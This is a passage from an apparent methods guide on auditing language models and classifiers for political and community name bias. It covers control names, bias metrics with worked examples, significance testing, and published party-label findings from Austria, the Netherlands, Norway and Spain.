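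A grammatical translation may still sound more positive or negative than the original. According to the 2026 audit, political terms often carry connotations that don't transfer between languages. Before comparing languages, the auditor should have native speakers label the sentiment of each translation with the name blanked out. If English readers call the example positive and Russian readers call it neutral, the two versions don't test the same thing.

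### Sampling politicians and parties

The choice of names depends on the purpose of the audit. An audit of a German news classifier should use mainly German politicians. The 2025 study had a worldwide scope, so Elbouanani and colleagues began with everyone listed as a politician in Wikidata, a public database, and counted how often news articles mentioned them. Americans made up more than a quarter of the resulting pool, and centrists far outnumbered politicians at the extremes, so they limited the number of people from each country and sampled more heavily from the rarer political positions.

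Choosing politicians by fame makes sense because a name the model has never encountered can't trigger any political associations, so the classifier will look fair. If the list contains famous leaders of one party and unknown backbenchers of another, the first party will show larger effects even if the model treats both parties alike. The auditor should match parties on news mentions or on office held, such as leader with leader. It also helps to ask the model which party each person belongs to and report the names it gets wrong separately.

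The names of extremely controversial people are likely to reveal whether a classifier's predictions depend on the name, so Prabhakaran and colleagues chose such people by how often their Wikipedia pages were edited. Results from a list like this show that a problem exists, but they probably overstate its size for ordinary politicians.

Someone also has to read the finished list. The 2025 list included Hitler, Stalin and John F. Kennedy, as well as Giovanni Falcone, an Italian judge known for fighting organised crime. "Joseph Stalin kept his promise to repair the flooded schools" is a much stranger sentence than the Merkel version, so an unusual score for it is weak evidence of how the classifier treats current parties.

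Party membership changes too. Wikidata links Donald Trump to the Republican, Democratic and Reform parties and lists him as an independent. The 2025 study used the entry that Wikidata marks as preferred or, if there was none, the most recent one. This works for current news, but for older text the auditor needs the person's party when the text was written.

An audit that groups parties into left and right also needs a rule for assigning them. The 2025 study turned each party's labels into numbers, from −3 for far left to +3 for far right, then averaged them and rounded away from the centre. A party labelled both "centre" and "centre-right" averages 0.5, so it counts as centre-right. This rule makes the outer groups larger, so an audit should also report results for each party.

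### Control names

Even in a carefully balanced list of politicians, political leaning will be correlated with other characteristics. In the 2026 audit, 32% of the left-wing politicians were women, compared with 12% of the far-right ones. Suppose a classifier's scores don't depend on politics but are 0.10 higher for women than for men. The left-wing group would then score about 0.02 higher than the far-right group, because (0.32 − 0.12) × 0.10 = 0.02. An auditor could easily mistake this for political bias. Dropping names until the groups match is often impractical. In the 2025 study, men made up 90% of the far-right group, and balancing gender would have meant discarding much of the list.

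A control name is an invented name with the same apparent gender and origin as a real one but no political associations. For Trump, it might be "Dennis Whitcomb", and the auditor would compare these two sentences:

*Donald Trump kept his promise to repair the flooded schools.*

*Dennis Whitcomb kept his promise to repair the flooded schools.*

In the example above, the control names would show the same 0.02 gap as the real names, which would suggest that gender is the cause. If the gap were 0.08 for real names and 0.02 for controls, politics would probably explain the remaining 0.06, although fame could also contribute.

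Elbouanani and colleagues had GPT-4 invent one control name for each politician, using the politician's gender, birth year and country. The birth year matters because first names suggest an age. The researchers did not check whether the new names had political associations, and "Vladimir" appeared often among the controls with the lowest scores. Shwartz and colleagues found that a first name alone, such as "Donald", can suggest a politician. An auditor should search for each invented name, avoid the first names of famous leaders, and give each politician several controls so that one unlucky choice has little effect.

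Party names need invented controls as well. "Freedom Party" is a bad choice because it suggests a political programme and resembles the names of real parties. Even "Larch Party" might sound environmentalist, so several invented names are better than one.

### Community terms

Names and vocabulary can reveal a person's community without stating it. In *The "Colonial Impulse" of Natural Language Processing*, Das, Guha and colleagues (2024) tested Bengali sentiment tools with explicit and implicit signs of community. Their test set has 11,724 pairs of sentences that differ only in an explicit reference to Hindus or Muslims. Another 8,834 pairs use vocabulary from the Bangladeshi and Indian varieties of Bengali. The set also includes sentences with given names and kinship words, but these are not in matched pairs, so their other words may differ too. An auditor should build matched pairs where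 possible.

The example sentence, shown here in English, can carry each kind of sign:

| Sign | Hindu or Indian version | Muslim or Bangladeshi version |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | A Hindu teacher kept her promise to repair the flooded school. | A Muslim teacher kept her promise to repair the flooded school. |
| Given name | Lakshmi kept her promise… | Fatema kept her promise… |
| Kinship word | My *didi* kept her promise… | My *apa* kept her promise… |
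| Dialect | …to repair the school damaged by *jol* | …to repair the school damaged by *pani* |

Explicit labels make clear which community the test concerns. But people rarely mention a teacher's religion when it is irrelevant, and doing so can sound pointed. Given names are more natural, although they may also suggest age, class or caste. No name has an exact counterpart in another community, so the test needs many names from each.

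Both *didi* and *apa* mean "elder sister". Bengali Hindus commonly use the first and Bengali Muslims the second, so swapping them changes the community but not the family relationship. However, "Didi" is also the popular nickname of Mamata Banerjee, a long-serving chief minister of West Bengal. Without "my" before "Didi", the sentence "Didi kept her promise to repair the flooded school" sounds like a report about her, and the test then measures political bias instead of religious bias.

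Dialect words are the easiest to get wrong. *Jol* and *pani* both mean "water". Das and colleagues describe *jol* as the Bangladeshi word and *pani* as the Indian one, but *pani* is usually associated with Bangladesh and *jol* with India. Usage also differs by religion, since Hindus in Bangladesh often say *jol*. Speakers from each community should therefore check every pair and say what else the words suggest to them.

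### Spelling, honorifics and nicknames

The main test should use one standard form of each name, normally the full name without a title. Otherwise, a difference between two politicians may come from the way the sentence refers to them. The auditor can then take a smaller set of sentences and vary the form while keeping the person or community the same:

- **Spelling and transliteration.** "Mohammed" and "Muhammad" are forms of the same name, and many Bengali speakers type their language in Latin letters. A classifier may know one form and not the other.
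- **Mixed languages.** A social media user might write "Amar didi tar promise rekhechen", which is Bengali apart from the English word "promise". A test in formal Bengali may miss errors on text like this.
- **Honorifics.** Adding "-ji" to an Indian politician's name shows respect and can properly make a sentence more positive. Bengali verbs also have respectful and ordinary forms, so both versions of a pair must use the same one.
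- **Abbreviations.** "SP" can mean the Socialist Party in the Netherlands or the Samajwadi Party in India. The rest of the text has to make clear which one it is.
- **Nicknames.** "AOC" is mostly a short way to refer to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but "Crooked Hillary" is an insult. A nickname that expresses an opinion changes the correct label and does not belong in a test of spelling.

### How mistakes show in the results

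A small trial run will expose many faults before the full test. Each of the common ones leaves a recognisable pattern:

| Fault | Typical pattern | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical swap | Scores change for nearly every inserted name, including controls | Read the sentences with the largest changes |
| Altered fact | One sentence separates names by country or office, while similar sentences do not | Remove the title or drop the sentence |
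| Translation shift | Real and control names move together in one language | Have native speakers relabel the sentence with a blank |
| Name unknown to the model | A politician's scores match those of the control names | Ask the model who the person is |
| Outdated affiliation | A politician's scores resemble those of a former party | Check the party against the date of the text |
| Control name with associations | One control differs from others of the same gender and origin | Replace it |

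These patterns justify a closer look, but they don't prove a fault. For example, a well-known politician's name may get the same predictions as the control names because the classifier ignores the name.

If a sentence turns out to be faulty, the auditor should remove it for every name. Removing only the odd results would mean testing different politicians on different sentences. The auditor could also easily delete evidence of bias against one party by accident.

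## Calculating name sensitivity

The auditor runs the classifier on every sentence with every name and puts the results in a table with one row per sentence and one column per name. Researchers have proposed many ways to summarize such a table in a few numbers, and different methods can lead to different conclusions.

In the example below, the score is the probability that a sentence is positive towards the politician it mentions. Sentences that score at least 0.5 are labelled "positive". In the version without a name, "the politician" replaces the name.

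| Sentence | No name | Politician A | Politician B | Politician C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

C's name lowers every score and flips the labels of sentences 2 and 4. B's name barely changes the scores, but it flips the label of sentence 4, whose score was close to the threshold.

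A fine-tuned classifier normally outputs such scores directly. For a zero-shot classifier, the auditor can use the probability the model assigns to each label word, as Elbouanani and colleagues did in their 2026 audit. If the model's provider hides these probabilities, the auditor can run each prompt many times and use the share of "positive" answers as the score.

### Measures that use scores

Prabhakaran and colleagues defined three measures of how much names change scores. Let $f(x)$ be the score of sentence $x$ without a name, $f(x_n)$ its score with name $n$, and $X$ the set of sentences. **ScoreSens** is the mean score shift for one name:

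$$\text{ScoreSens}(n)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\big(f(x_n)-f(x)\big)$$

For C, the shifts are −0.14, −0.09, −0.07 and −0.10, so the mean is −0.10. The mean is +0.025 for A and −0.01 for B. The sign shows whether a name raises or lowers scores on average, but opposite shifts cancel out. A name that raised half the scores by 0.20 and lowered the other half by 0.20 would have a mean shift of zero.

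**ScoreDev** and **ScoreRange** describe how far apart the names are. For each sentence, the auditor calculates the standard deviation of the scores across names, or the highest score minus the lowest, and then averages the results over all sentences:

$$\text{ScoreDev}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\operatorname{sd}_n f(x_n)\qquad \text{ScoreRange}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\Big(\max_n f(x_n)-\min_n f(x_n)\Big)$$

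In the example, the ranges are 0.18, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.11, so ScoreRange is 0.125. ScoreDev is 0.053. Neither measure shows which politician does worse. Adding names can widen the range but never narrow it, so ScoreRange is a poor way to compare an audit of 20 names with an audit of 1,000.

The **counterfactual token fairness gap** of Garg and colleagues is the average size of the score change, ignoring its sign. If $\Phi(x)$ is the set of swapped versions of $x$, the gap for one text is:

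$$\text{Gap}(x)=\frac{1}{|\Phi(x)|}\sum_{x'\in\Phi(x)}|f(x)-f(x')|$$

The gap for a whole dataset is the average over its texts. Shifts in opposite directions can't cancel out, but the result depends on which text the auditor starts from. In the example, the gap is 0.047 when the auditor starts from the sentences without names. It would be 0.08 if the original sentences had all mentioned A and the auditor had swapped in B and C.

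Garg and colleagues applied the measure to comments of at most ten tokens (words or parts of words), because swaps in short texts are more likely to make sense. Their original toxicity model had a gap of 0.140 on harmless comments and 0.241 on toxic ones. Part of the gap on toxic comments may be legitimate, since changing the group named in a toxic comment can remove the insult.

### Measures that use labels

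**LabelDist**, also from Prabhakaran and colleagues, compares two sets of sentences: those labelled "positive" without a name and those labelled "positive" with a given name. The Jaccard distance between sets $P$ and $Q$ is the share of their combined members that belong to only one of them:

$$J(P,Q)=1-\frac{|P\cap Q|}{|P\cup Q|}$$

LabelDist is the average of this distance over all names. Without a name, the classifier labels sentences 1, 2 and 4 positive. A's name leaves this set unchanged, so its distance is 0. B's name removes one of the three sentences, for a distance of 1/3, and C's name removes two, for a distance of 2/3. LabelDist is therefore 1/3.

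Only 3 of the 12 named versions, or 25%, have a different label from the nameless one. LabelDist is higher, at one third, because it leaves out sentence 3, which is never positive. The difference can be much larger when the label is rare. Suppose a classifier marks 20 of 1,000 comments as toxic, and adding a name removes the label from 5 of these and adds it to 5 others. The distance is 1 − 15/25 = 0.40, although only 1% of the comments changed label. An auditor should therefore also report the share of labels that changed.

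For their 2025 study of politicians, Elbouanani and colleagues measured disagreement among names with entropy, which is zero when every name gets the same label and highest when the names are evenly split between labels. If $p_l$ is the share of names that receive label $l$ in a sentence, the **inconsistency score** is:

$$\text{IC}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}H(x)\qquad H(x)=-\sum_l p_l\log_2 p_l$$

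All three names get the same label in sentences 1 and 3, so the entropy of each is 0. In sentences 2 and 4 the names split two to one, so the entropy of each is 0.918 bits. The average over the four sentences is 0.459 bits. The maximum is 1 bit with two possible labels and 1.585 bits with three, so scores from tasks with different numbers of labels are not directly comparable.

Entropy can also be low when a classifier has a serious problem with one person. If a classifier gave one of the study's 1,319 politicians the wrong label in every sentence and treated the other 1,318 identically, the inconsistency score would be only 0.009 bits.

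*The* **Entity Bias Index** measures the effect of attributing a text to a party. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* introduced it for a model's votes on motions, but it works equally well for labels. Let $R(n,x)$ be 1 if the answer is "for" when party $n$ is named and 0 if it is "against", and let $R(-,x)$ be the answer with no party:

$$\text{EBI}(n)=\frac{100\%}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\big(R(n,x)-R(-,x)\big)$$

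If A, B and C are parties and "positive" means "for", the index is 0 for A, −25% for B and −50% for C. The index shows the net direction of the label changes, so opposite changes cancel out. If a party's name turned 10% of the answers from "against" to "for" and another 10% from "for" to "against", the party would score zero even though a fifth of the answers had changed. It is therefore better to report the flips in each direction separately. A classifier with a third label, such as "neither", needs a separate count for each kind of change.

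None of these measures uses the correct labels. If the wording of sentence 4 determines its label whichever name appears, the different predictions for A and B show that the classifier got one version wrong, but not which one.

### Standardised scores hide practical size

The 2026 audit covered 12 tasks with between two and six labels each, so Elbouanani and colleagues needed a common scale. They gave each label $l$ a weight $w_l$, with higher weights for more favourable labels, and calculated the expected weight for each name. They then subtracted the average for all names in that sentence, $\mu_x$, and divided by the standard deviation across names, $\sigma_x$:

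$$s(n,x)=\sum_l w_l\,P(l\mid x,n)\qquad \Delta(n)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\frac{s(n,x)-\mu_x}{\sigma_x}$$

A second average, over tasks, gives each name an overall score.

If "positive" has a weight of 1 and every other label has a weight of 0, $s$ is the score given in the example. In sentence 1, the average is 0.72 and the standard deviation is 0.075, so C's standardised score is (0.62 − 0.72)/0.075, or about −1.34. Over the four sentences, the standardised scores average +1.00 for A, +0.36 for B and −1.36 for C.

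B now appears to benefit from a positive bias, although its name slightly lowered the original scores compared with using no name. The standardised score instead compares B with the average of a list that includes C, and B does better than that average. Adding or removing other politicians can therefore change B's standardised score even if the classifier treats B the same way.

If every difference between the names shrank a hundredfold while the average for each sentence stayed the same, the scores in sentence 1 would become 0.7208, 0.7202 and 0.7190. The standard deviation would shrink a hundredfold too, so the standardised scores would still be +1.00, +0.36 and −1.36. But ScoreRange would fall from 0.125 to 0.00125, and the three names would get identical labels in every sentence. Standardised scores can therefore rank names without showing whether the differences between them matter in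 practice.

The 2026 audit measures effect size with Cohen's $d$, which has the same limitation. Cohen's $d$ divides the difference between two group averages by the spread of the scores. A large $d$ means the groups' scores overlap little, which can be true even when no label changes.

LabelDist would stay at 1/3 in the shrunken example, because all three names would still push sentence 4 below the threshold. Comparing real names with control names, rather than with a sentence that has no name, separates this effect of naming anyone at all from the effect of naming a particular politician.

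### What each measure shows

| Measure | Direction? | Size of the score change? | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScoreSens | Yes | Yes, but opposite shifts cancel | A +0.025, B −0.01, C −0.10 |
| ScoreDev | No | Yes | 0.053 |
| ScoreRange | No | Yes, between the two extreme names | 0.125 |
| Counterfactual token fairness gap | No | Yes | 0.047 |
| LabelDist | No | No, only changes in labels | 1/3 |
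| Inconsistency score | No | No, only disagreement between labels | 0.459 bits |
| Entity Bias Index | Yes | No, only the net change in labels | A 0, B −25%, C −50% |
| Standardised score | Yes, relative to the other names | No | A +1.00, B +0.36, C −1.36 |

LabelDist and the inconsistency score don't measure the direction or size of a change in the classifier's score. They are still useful because people usually act on labels rather than scores.

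Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers and organized 22 bias measures into one scheme. All six swap-test measures use scores instead of labels. Of the 15 measures that can compare more than two groups, only two show the direction of the bias. They recommend reporting at least one measure based on scores and one based on labels, with separate results for each group where possible, since an average over many groups can hide bias against one of them. They also warn against reporting ratios without the original scores. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles a score but would not change the label at a threshold of 0.5.

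For most audits, the most informative combination is each name's mean score shift and its number of flips in each direction. The auditor should decide before the test how large a change would matter, for instance flips in more than 1% of clear sentences.

### The 2019 perturbation study

Prabhakaran and colleagues introduced the three score measures and LabelDist in their 2019 study and called the method perturbation sensitivity analysis. They replaced a pronoun with the names of controversial people in 4,000 comments, 1,000 each from Facebook comments on politicians' posts, Facebook comments on other public figures' posts, Reddit and the forum Fitocracy. The toxicity model gave scores from 0 to 1 and the sentiment model from −1 to +1.

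| Measure | Toxicity model | Sentiment model |
|---|---|---|
| ScoreDev | 0.022 to 0.025 | 0.070 to 0.083 |
| ScoreRange | 0.103 to 0.118 | 0.360 to 0.420 |

The ranges in the table cover the four collections. Comments on public figures' posts gave the highest values for both models. Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that the sentiment model was much more sensitive to names than the toxicity model. Part of the difference arises because the sentiment model's scale is twice as long. Halving its results gives a ScoreRange of 0.18 to 0.21, which is still well above the toxicity model's.

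The average effect of any one name was much smaller than these ranges. On Reddit comments, some names raised the toxicity score by a little over 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. Politicians and actors tended to get higher toxicity scores than musicians and athletes.

Even so, the names changed many labels. LabelDist for the toxicity model ranged from 0.10 to 0.40, depending on the threshold. Prabhakaran and colleagues take this to mean that roughly 10% to 40% of the comments labelled toxic could flip. These percentages don't apply to all comments.

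They also found that names had less effect on comments with high toxicity scores (a correlation of −0.48 between the original score and the size of the change). Yet LabelDist remained high at high thresholds, which surprised them. This is probably because few comments score above a high threshold, so a handful of flips makes up a large share of the set.

The study showed, without new human labels, that two competitive models reacted to names in real comments. But without labels, it can't show how many of the changes were errors. The comparison with a pronoun also mixes the effect of a particular name with the effect of using any name. The 0.10 to 0.40 range describes only one toxicity model from 2019.

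### Testing whether a difference could be chance

#### Comparing the same sentences

Scores usually vary more between sentences than between names. In the worked example, A's scores run from 0.30 to 0.80 and C's from 0.20 to 0.62. A *t*-test that treats the scores as two unrelated groups gives a *p*-value of 0.39, so a difference this large would not be unusual even if the names had no effect. But A scores higher than C in every sentence, by 0.18, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.11. A paired *t*-test, which uses only these differences, gives a *p*-value of 0.007.

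The *t*-test assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve, which is hard to check with four sentences. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test avoids this assumption by ranking the differences by size and comparing the ranks of the positive and negative ones. With four sentences, though, its two-sided *p*-value can't fall below 0.125, however strong the effect, and getting below 0.05 takes at least six sentences.

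A small *p*-value also does not show how large an effect is. Czarnowska and colleagues tested two sentiment models on 60 sentence templates for each of several characteristics, including religion, disability and nationality. Nationality had the least effect on the models' results overall, yet its *p*-value for one model was about 10⁻¹⁴.

#### Ordered logistic regression

For labels with a natural order, such as negative, neutral and positive, an auditor can use ordered logistic regression. Vallejo Vera and Driggers used it to analyse 200 Austrian policy statements on immigration. They gave every statement to four language models with each of four party cues and with no party. In a standard form of the model, $y_{ij}$ is the label of statement $i$ with party cue $j$, and $k$ is one of the labels:

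$$\ln\frac{P(y_{ij}\le k)}{P(y_{ij}>k)}=\tau_k-(\beta_j+\alpha_i)$$

The cut-points $\tau_k$ mark the boundaries between labels. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the effect of the party cue, and a positive value makes favourable labels more likely. The sentence effect $\alpha_i$ measures how positive the statement is regardless of which party it names, so the regression compares versions of the same statement, much like a paired test.

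Estimating sentence effects as fixed effects gives each sentence its own value, which tends to exaggerate the party coefficients when each sentence has only a few versions. Random intercepts, which treat the sentences as draws from a larger population, are usually safer in a small test.

The coefficients are easy to misread, so an auditor should also report the effect as a change in probability. In the Austrian data, the coefficient for the Green Party cue was 0.56 without sentence fixed effects and 2.37 with them. It grew because accounting for differences between sentences leaves less unexplained variation, which stretches the scale of the coefficients, not because the party's influence on the labels quadrupled. Vallejo Vera and Driggers therefore also report that the cue made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely.

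#### Clustering by sentence and name

Including sentence effects doesn't make all the answers independent. A party cue may change the answers for one statement unusually strongly in all four models, and those four answers then provide less evidence than answers for four different statements would. Answers about the same politician are also related. If a classifier gives one far-right leader low scores because of a scandal, testing that name in 1,000 sentences provides little evidence about other far-right politicians.

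In their 2026 audit, Elbouanani and colleagues handled repeated names by averaging all the scores for each politician, company or country before running any test. The sample size was therefore the number of names, not the number of prompts. They used the Wilcoxon test to compare the same names under two conditions, such as two languages, and the Mann-Whitney test to check whether one group of names tended to score higher than another, such as men's names compared with women's.

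This is a sound approach to variation between names, but averaging over sentences hides how much the result depends on the sentences chosen. Politicians from the same party are also not independent of each other. The audit's far-right group, for example, contained 113 politicians from 42 parties. If a model mainly reacts to the party, the effective sample size is closer to 42 than to 113.

A bootstrap can account for variation from both the choice of sentences and the choice of names. The auditor draws a new set of sentences at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and does the same with the names. If the list includes several politicians per party, the auditor draws whole parties instead of individual names. The auditor recalculates the result for several thousand such draws, and the middle 95% of the values give an approximate confidence interval. Alternatively, the auditor can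 fit a regression with random effects for names and sentences.

#### Correcting for many comparisons

An audit that tests enough names will find some apparent bias by chance. With 1,319 politicians and a significance cut-off of 0.05, about 66 would appear to differ from the rest even if the classifier treated everyone alike.

The same problem affects comparisons between groups. Elbouanani and colleagues (2025) compared eight political alignments in pairs, in both directions, for each combination of seven models and six languages. That makes 56 tests per combination and 2,352 in total. They treated *p*-values below 0.01 as significant, so about 24 tests would be significant by chance if there were no bias.

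The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of tests. With 56 tests for one combination of model and language, the cut-off falls from 0.05 to about 0.0009. One of the study's own examples of significant bias, the Aya model's preference for left-wing over far-left politicians in French, would no longer be significant (*p* = 0.0029), though the same model's preference for left-wing over far-right politicians would be (*p* < 0.0001).

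The Bonferroni correction suits an audit that makes a few important claims that must each be reliable. For a first search through hundreds of politicians, the Benjamini-Hochberg method is less likely to miss real effects, and it limits the expected share of false alarms among the names it flags. With either method, the auditor should choose the main comparisons in advance and report all of them, including those that showed no significant difference.

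### Repeated runs as a noise baseline

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Its temperature setting controls how random its output is, and setting it to zero reduces this variation but doesn't always eliminate it. The auditor should therefore send some prompts several times unchanged. If swapping a name flips 6% of labels and repeating the same prompt flips 5%, most of the apparent name sensitivity is noise.

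The measures that ignore direction need this baseline because random changes always push ScoreDev, ScoreRange and the fairness gap upwards, whereas they tend to cancel out in a mean score shift. Suppose names have no effect on a classifier's scores, which vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.02. The expected absolute difference between two identical runs is about 0.023. The expected range is 0.034 for 3 names and 0.10 for 100 names. An auditor who saw only the range of 0.10 could wrongly conclude that the classifier scores politicians very differently.

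Vallejo Vera and Driggers ran every prompt ten times at temperature zero and measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The two Llama models scored close to 1. The two OpenAI models were less consistent, although most scores were near or above 0.8. Consistency did not differ significantly between party cues, so noise probably doesn't explain the differences they found between parties. Taking the majority label from ten runs did not improve agreement with human coders overall. Repeated runs can therefore measure noise, but they can't correct a model's consistent errors.

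A fine-tuned classifier on the auditor's own computer will often give identical scores on repeated runs, so its noise baseline is zero. Small, non-political changes of wording can still move a score, and the auditor can measure this effect by swapping one control name for another or by rephrasing the instructions. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* used reworded instructions for its Dutch and Norwegian motions. Smaller models sometimes changed their votes, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini were highly stable. The models were casting their own votes on motions with no party named, so an audit of party cues would have to repeat the check with the cues included.

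### Why more prompts don't replace varied sentences and names

The 2025 study produced nearly 25 million answers by combining 450 sentences with 1,319 names, seven models and six languages. The 2026 audit produced 1.9 billion answers from 12,300 sentence templates and 2,412 names. It paired politicians, countries and companies only with the templates written for their own group, and ran each combination in 192 versions that differed only in model, language and prompt. Those versions are useful for comparing models and languages, but they add no new politicians or situations.

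A simple formula shows why this matters. Suppose an auditor wants to estimate the average score shift for one party's politicians, using $N$ names, $S$ sentences and $R$ identical runs. If the effects of names and sentences simply add up, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true average, is:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{name}}^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{sentence}}^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{N\,S\,R}}$$

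The three $\sigma$ terms are the standard deviations of the shift between names, between sentences and between identical runs. Let them be 0.05, 0.05 and 0.02:

| Names | Sentences | Runs | Total prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 100 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.007 |

Running the small test 1,000 times barely improves the estimate, because repetition reduces only the last term, which was already tiny. The larger set of names and sentences cuts the error by two thirds with a tenth as many prompts.

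The formula assumes that the names and sentences are random samples of the cases the audit is meant to cover. A thousand sentences that one language model wrote in the same journalistic style may contain less variety than a hundred real posts on different subjects. Adding more European news sentences also can't show how a classifier treats the same politicians in Bengali Facebook comments.

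## What tests of party labels and politicians' names have found

In most published tests of language models, the names of right-wing parties and politicians led to less favourable results than names from the left or centre. But on less divisive issues, the choice of party name made no systematic difference, and a Polish model gave its lowest scores to the governing coalition, not the party furthest to the right.

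### Party labels on immigration statements

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer tested human coders with 200 statements on immigration and integration from Austrian election manifestos of 1986 to 2013. They removed anything that revealed the party, then showed each statement either without a party or attributed to the Greens (left), the Social Democrats (centre-left), the People's Party (centre-right) or the Freedom Party (far right). For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" could become "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". Ten coders each saw a randomly chosen version of every statement and labelled it as positive towards immigration, negative, or neutral or unclear.

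The Green label made "positive" more likely, and the Freedom Party label made "negative" more likely. The labels of the two parties nearer the centre had no detectable effect.

In their 2025 replication, Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model labelled every statement in all five versions. Compared with no party label, the average changes in percentage points were:

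| Party label | Positive | Neutral or unclear | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 | −3.0 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats | +6.7 | −1.0 | −5.6 |
| Freedom Party | −15.9 | −1.3 | +17.2 |

The People's Party label made answers slightly more negative, but the effect was statistically significant only when the regression accounted for differences between statements. The models' answers changed with the party even when the instructions were to ignore it.

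"Positive" here means favourable to immigration, so the Green result doesn't show that the models favour the Greens. The models may have learned, correctly, that the Greens are more open to immigration than the Freedom Party. But they were instructed to judge what the statement conveys and could answer "unclear", so a party's name should not have determined how they labelled an unclear statement. With the Social Democrats' name attached, GPT-4o changed 18% of its neutral labels to positive and none to negative.

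The Freedom Party's name also affected statements whose wording had seemed clear. When a statement carried the party's name, the two OpenAI models were more likely than the human coders to change its label from "positive" to "neutral". This change is harder to defend as a sensible use of context.

GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders also varied by party. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 for statements with the Social Democrats' label and 0.37 for those with the Freedom Party's. The coders saw the party names too, so their labels are not a neutral standard. Even so, the quality of GPT-4o's labels will probably differ between these parties when it is used to compare them on immigration.

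### Party labels on less divisive issues

Vallejo Vera and Driggers then repeated the test on other subjects, using the same four party labels and the same four models. They drew 200 statements at random from a collection of 12,329 from Austrian parliamentary debates and party press releases of 1995 to 2013. Most concerned issues that were less divisive than immigration and on which a reader would have no strong expectation about each party's position.

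This time, the choice of party had no systematic effect, and neither model treated the Greens differently from the Freedom Party. Naming any party did change some answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave more negative labels when a statement came with a party name, and GPT-4o gave fewer. GPT-4o produced so few positive labels that the researchers had to analyse its choice between "neutral" and "negative" separately.

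The Freedom Party's name lowered the models' labels on immigration but not on other subjects, which suggests that the models are not biased against the party in general. The results fit a narrower explanation, that a party's name affects the label mainly when the model has learned the party's position on the issue.

The difference in results may not come from the issues alone, because the second set came from debates and press releases instead of manifestos, and its original labels recorded sentiment, not stance on immigration. A test with 200 statements can also miss small effects. But the immigration test was the same size and detected the Social Democrats' effect of 6.7 percentage points, so effects much larger than that would probably have shown up in the second set.

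The choice of topics can decide an audit's result. An auditor who tested these models only on immigration statements would see signs of a serious problem with party names in general, while one who left immigration out would miss the problem entirely.

### Why the human and model coefficients are not comparable

The regression coefficients in the Austrian results can't directly show whether party labels influenced the models more than they influenced people. The Green label's coefficient was 0.96 to 1.06 for the human coders. For the models, it was 0.56 without statement effects and 2.19 to 2.37 with them. The label therefore appears to have influenced the models about half as much as people if statement effects are left out, but more than twice as much if they are included.

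The human regressions included statement effects, so their coefficients shouldn't be compared with 0.56. Even 0.96 and 2.37 are on different scales, because a coefficient in ordered logistic regression measures the effect of a party label relative to the variation that the regression can't explain. The method assumes that each label comes from a hidden positivity score plus random variation, and it always sets the standard deviation of that variation to about 1.81.

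Suppose a Green label makes both people and models read a statement as 1 point more positive. If the unexplained variation has a standard deviation of 2 points for people and 0.8 points for models, the coefficient is 1.81/2, or about 0.91, for people and 1.81/0.8, or about 2.26, for models. These are close to the published coefficients, even though the label has the same effect on both groups in this example. Ten people probably do vary more in how they read a statement than four models that get the same instructions.

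Ratios within one regression avoid this problem because the scale cancels out. The Social Democrats' coefficient was 46% as large as the Greens' for the models (1.10 against 2.37) and about zero for the human coders, although the human estimate's margin of error extends to roughly 40%. This supports Vallejo Vera and Driggers's conclusion that people react mainly to parties at the extremes, while the models also react to more moderate ones.

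The best way to compare the models with people would be to measure how often the same reader labels a statement differently when only the party changes. This can be measured for the models but not for the people, because no coder saw a statement twice. When a statement was negative without a party, the models labelled its Freedom Party version "negative" nearly 100% of the time, compared with 80% for people. Some of the human inconsistency may be ordinary disagreement between coders rather than an effect of the party.

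### Votes on parliamentary motions

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) tested party names on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. The researchers kept only the part of each motion that proposes an action, because the introductions often contain persuasive language. They attributed each motion to every party in turn (15 in the Netherlands, 9 in Norway and 10 in Spain) and compared the models' answers with their answers when no party was named.

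The models had to vote on each motion, not label its content. They could vote for or against it, and in Spain they could also abstain. A model might vote against a motion because the far-right Dutch party PVV supposedly proposed it, and still correctly recognise that the motion calls for lower taxes. Real legislators also consider who proposed a motion. The results therefore show that party names affect the models' support for a policy, but not that the names would change a stance or sentiment label.

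The names of right-wing and far-right parties reduced support most consistently. In the Netherlands, both the conservative-liberal VVD and the PVV had this effect. In Norway, the clearest cases were the Conservatives and the Progress Party, and in Spain they were the People's Party and Vox. GPT-4o mini showed the pattern strongly in all three countries.

Other models followed no clear ideological order. Llama 2 7B tended to become more supportive when the prompt named a party, and in Spain it did so for parties across the political spectrum. Mistral 7B became less supportive of nearly all the Norwegian parties but showed little negative effect in the other two countries. Aguila-7B, a model built for Spanish, changed its vote in both directions for the same parties. These results suggest that some small models react erratically to any party name, which an auditor could mistake for political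 bias.

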